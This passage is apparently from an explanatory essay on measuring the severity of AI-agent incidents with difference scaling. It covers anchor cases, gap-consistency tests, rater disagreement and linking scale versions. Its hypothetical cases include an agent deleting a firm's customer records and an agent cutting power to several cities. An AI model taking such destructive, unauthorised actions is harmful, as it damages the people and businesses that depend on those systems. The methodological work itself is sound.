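| Outage | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Medicare files | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Research cluster | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Three companies | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Indian records | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Hugging Face | 10.0 | 2.5 |

The gap from the Indian records to Hugging Face is 2.5, and the gap from the outage to the Medicare files is 1.5. The difference of 1 is half of $\sigma$, so the model predicts that 69% of raters will choose the upper gap. If 28 of the 40 raters (70%) choose it, the prediction is good.

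*Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) warns that when the model has to use absolute distances, the computer may stop at values that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. Once the earlier votes have settled the order, the formula contains no absolute values and the logarithm of $L$ has no such false peaks. The paper also points out that the method assumes a single dimension. If half the raters think mainly of stolen data and half of disruption, one set of positions may describe neither half well.

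The assumed distribution of error matters less than in Thurstone's method. Maloney and Yang tried several other distributions when fitting the model to data, and the cases' positions on the scale hardly changed. However, most applications use ten or more cases, and according to Maloney and Knoblauch's *Measuring and Modeling Visual Appearance* (2020), nobody has systematically studied how accurate the method is with fewer.

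The method can reveal unevenness that a physical scale hides. In a demonstration by Knoblauch and Maloney, Knoblauch made 990 judgements comparing the gaps between scatterplots, charts of points that show how closely two quantities are related. The plots had correlations from 0 to 0.98. His scale was nearly flat from 0 to 0.3, but the short step from 0.9 to 0.98 took up a fifth of its length. The result is promising, but it comes from one experienced observer looking at charts, and most of the method's other uses also concern things people can see, such as gloss and colour. People may find gaps in harm much harder to compare.

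### Checking the answers for consistency

The fit produces positions even if the raters' answers make no sense as distances, so the builder also has to apply the gap test. Raters are unsure about close comparisons, so a single failure proves little. Suppose a rater compares two sets of three cases. Both steps are slightly larger in the first set, and the rater says so 60% of the time for each step. Under the model, the rater should call the whole span larger in the first set 69% of the time. Random error alone would make this rater fail the test about 22% of the time.

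Knoblauch and Maloney therefore compare the actual failures with those of simulated raters who follow the fitted model exactly. If the actual pattern is less probable than 95% of the simulated ones, they reject the model. Without overlapping gaps, seven cases allow only 7 such checks per rater, while ten allow 210, so passing with seven cases is weak evidence for the model.

Simulation can also provide margins of error for the positions. Knoblauch and Maloney simulate new answers and refit the scale many times. This treats every answer as independent, which is reasonable for one observer but too optimistic for a panel. Collecting 35 answers from each of 40 people provides less information about people in general than collecting one answer from each of 1,400 people. The builder should instead redraw raters at random, keeping each rater's answers together, and refit the scale to each new panel.

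### Cutting the line and filling the gaps

The builder now chooses two cases to fix the levels. If the Medicare files are level 1 and the Indian records are level 3, each level covers 2.5 units of the fitted line, and the level of any case is

$$1+2\times\frac{\psi-2.5}{7.5-2.5}.$$

This puts the note at 0, the outage at 0.4, the research cluster at 1.2, the three companies at 1.4 and Hugging Face at 4. No case is within half a level of 2.

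With a physical scale, the builder could interpolate between the tested points to find the stimulus for level 2. Maloney and Knoblauch describe an experiment by Rogers and colleagues (2016) that used difference scaling this way to choose four evenly spaced levels of colour strength and lightness. In the main experiment, people said only which of two patches was more colourful or lighter, and the fitted effect of each property rose in a straight line over the four levels. This is strong evidence for the even spacing, because it held up in a different task.

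The builder has to find or write another case, because an existing incident can't be made slightly worse. For example, an agent might delete a small firm's customer records, which take the firm a week to restore. The builder can't simply call this level 2, because raters have to place the new case by comparing gaps that involve it, and they might put it at 5.5, or level 2.2.

The scale also needs cases more severe than Hugging Face. Suppose raters place a day-long shutdown of a hospital's computers at 15 (level 6) and a national emergency, in which an agent cuts off power to several cities for a week, at 25 (level 10). There are now ten cases and 210 questions without overlaps. Answering them all at 22 seconds each would take over an hour, so each rater can answer a random selection.

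### Two meanings of the top level

Many scales define their levels by their endpoints. Suppose two groups of raters both put no harm at 0 and the worst case at 100, but one group takes the worst case to be a national emergency and the other human extinction. The groups agree on the size of every gap between cases. Assume for now that extinction is at 100 on the fitted line.

| Case | Fitted position | Score if the top is a national emergency | Score if the top is extinction | Level fixed by the middle cases |
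|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare files | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Three companies | 3.5 | 14 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Indian records | 7.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Hugging Face | 10 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| National emergency | 25 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| Human extinction | 100 | off the scale | 100 | 40 |

With endpoint scaling, Hugging Face scores 40 in one group and 10 in the other, although the groups think it did the same amount of harm. An evaluator who switched from the first group to the second between years would report a 75% fall in severity. If the Medicare files and the Indian records fix the levels instead, both groups put Hugging Face at 4. They disagree only about whether the scale ends at level 10 or level 40.

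The position of extinction is also mostly a guess. Suppose all 40 raters say that the step from a national emergency to extinction is larger than the step from the note to the hospital shutdown. The most likely size of the larger step would then be infinite, as in Thurstone's method when all raters agree. If the answers are independent, the builder could say with 95% confidence only that extinction is above about 43 on the fitted line, which is level 17. Endpoint scaling would make every score depend on this unknown number, but middle anchors let the builder leave the top open and still measure everything below it.

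The two middle cases should be far apart, because an error in the gap between them changes the unit less when the gap is large. If the fit puts the gap between the Medicare files and the Indian records at 5.2 instead of 5.0, Hugging Face moves from level 4.0 to 3.9. If the builder had used the Medicare files and the research cluster, at levels 1.0 and 1.2, the same error of 0.2 would move Hugging Face to level 3.1.

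Middle anchors help only if the groups understand them in the same way, which is also true of anchoring vignettes. The agreement in the table is an assumption, and real groups may well disagree about the middle anchors too.

### When groups disagree about an anchor

The builder can find out by fitting a separate scale to each group's judgments. Suppose security engineers give the positions already shown, while privacy lawyers consider the Indian records worse than the Hugging Face breach. In the lawyers' own units, the note is at 0, the Medicare files at 5, the three companies at 7, Hugging Face at 20 and the Indian records at 24.

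Both groups put the note at zero, so multiplying by a single rate converts the lawyers' positions into the engineers' levels. That rate is $1/5 = 0.2$ levels per unit for the Medicare files and $4/20 = 0.2$ for Hugging Face, but $3/24 = 0.125$ for the Indian records. The builder could average the three rates, then drop one anchor at a time to see what changes.

| Anchors used | Rate | Three companies | Hugging Face | Indian records |
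|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.175 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Without the Medicare files | 0.163 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Without Hugging Face | 0.163 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Without the Indian records | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Engineers' levels, for comparison | | 1.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

With all three anchors, the lawyers seem to disagree with the engineers about everything. When the Indian records are no longer used as an anchor, the two groups disagree only about that case, which the lawyers put at 4.8 instead of 3.0. The simplest explanation is that the case is a bad anchor, although this rests on the agreement of only two other anchors. A builder who expects disputes should start with five or six anchors.

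The groups can then discuss the case, since one of them may have misread it. If they still disagree, the builder should stop using the Indian records as an anchor and publish both positions rather than the average of 3.9, a level neither group believes is right.

The choice of anchors matters most when different groups rate different incidents. Suppose only lawyers rate one incident, giving it 19 in their units, and only engineers rate another, giving it level 3.5. The lawyers' rating converts to level 3.1, 3.3 or 3.8, depending on the anchors. The evaluator should publish all three results and not claim that either incident was worse.

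Disagreement can also matter when both groups rate everything. In another invented comparison, company P has one incident like the Indian records and one like the Medicare files, while company Q has one like the Hugging Face incident and one like the outage. The engineers' averages are 2.0 for P and 2.2 for Q. The lawyers' averages, without the disputed anchor, are 2.9 for P and 2.2 for Q. So whether P or Q did more harm per incident depends on which group the evaluator asks.

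Both groups give R an average of 0.9, so they agree that it did the least harm per incident. This conclusion doesn't depend on the spacing, because R passes the dominance test against the other two.

### Linking a new version to the old one

This kind of scale will soon need revising, because agents will do things unlike any of the old cases. New raters and new cases give a new fit with its own zero and unit. To connect the versions, the builder keeps some cases in both and uses them to fit a linear formula that converts new positions to old levels.

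Suppose the new fit puts the Medicare files at 12, the Indian records at 28 and Hugging Face at 36. Their old levels were 1, 3 and 4, which gives

$$\text{old level}=0.125\times\text{new position}-0.5.$$

A new incident at 20 is therefore at level 2 on the old scale. The shared cases serve the same purpose as the questions that school test makers repeat in tests for neighbouring year groups.

The builder can draw the line from two shared cases but needs a third to check it. Suppose much worse incidents have happened in the meantime and Hugging Face now seems milder, so the new raters put it at 32. If the builder had kept only the Medicare files and Hugging Face, the new incident at 20 would convert to level 2.2, and nobody would notice the error. With the Indian records included, the builder would see them convert to 3.4 instead of 3, and could then drop each shared case in turn, as in the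 dispute between the engineers and the lawyers.

The new raters also have to answer some questions that compare old gaps with new ones. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* (2022) extends difference scaling to sets of stimuli that come from different originals, since fitting each set on its own doesn't show how the sets compare. The same problem would arise with incidents if raters compared old gaps only with old gaps and new gaps only with new gaps, even in the same session.

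Small errors in the links also accumulate. If each revision introduces a random error of about 4% in the unit, the error after four revisions will be about 8%. Linking every version directly to the original cases avoids this, as long as raters still understand those cases.

### When to settle for an ordinal scale

This method works only if the raters agree on the order of the cases. If some put the Indian records above Hugging Face and others put them below, the builder can try a narrower attribute, such as harm to privacy, and build a separate scale for disruption. If the raters still disagree, even an ordinal scale will have to leave those two cases unranked.

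If the raters agree on the order but fail the gap test more often than random error would explain, the builder should publish the order alone. Collecting more answers won't help, because no set of positions could fit the raters' judgments. If there are instead too few cases or raters, the builder may be able to add more later. Until then, it is better to publish numbered levels with a warning not to average them than positions with margins of error wider than a level.

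For disasters without precedent, estimating a countable quantity, such as deaths, may work better than judging the gaps between levels. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of approach where past data are scarce. Assessors use reference examples to estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. The paper borrows the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, which have far more failures to learn from. Still, raters can probably say whether a power cut would kill hundreds or thousands of people more reliably than they can say how many levels it is above the Hugging Face breach.

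Spacing is also unnecessary if the scale only has to trigger an action, as with the AI companies' capability thresholds. A company could, for example, tell the authorities about every incident at least as bad as the Medicare case.
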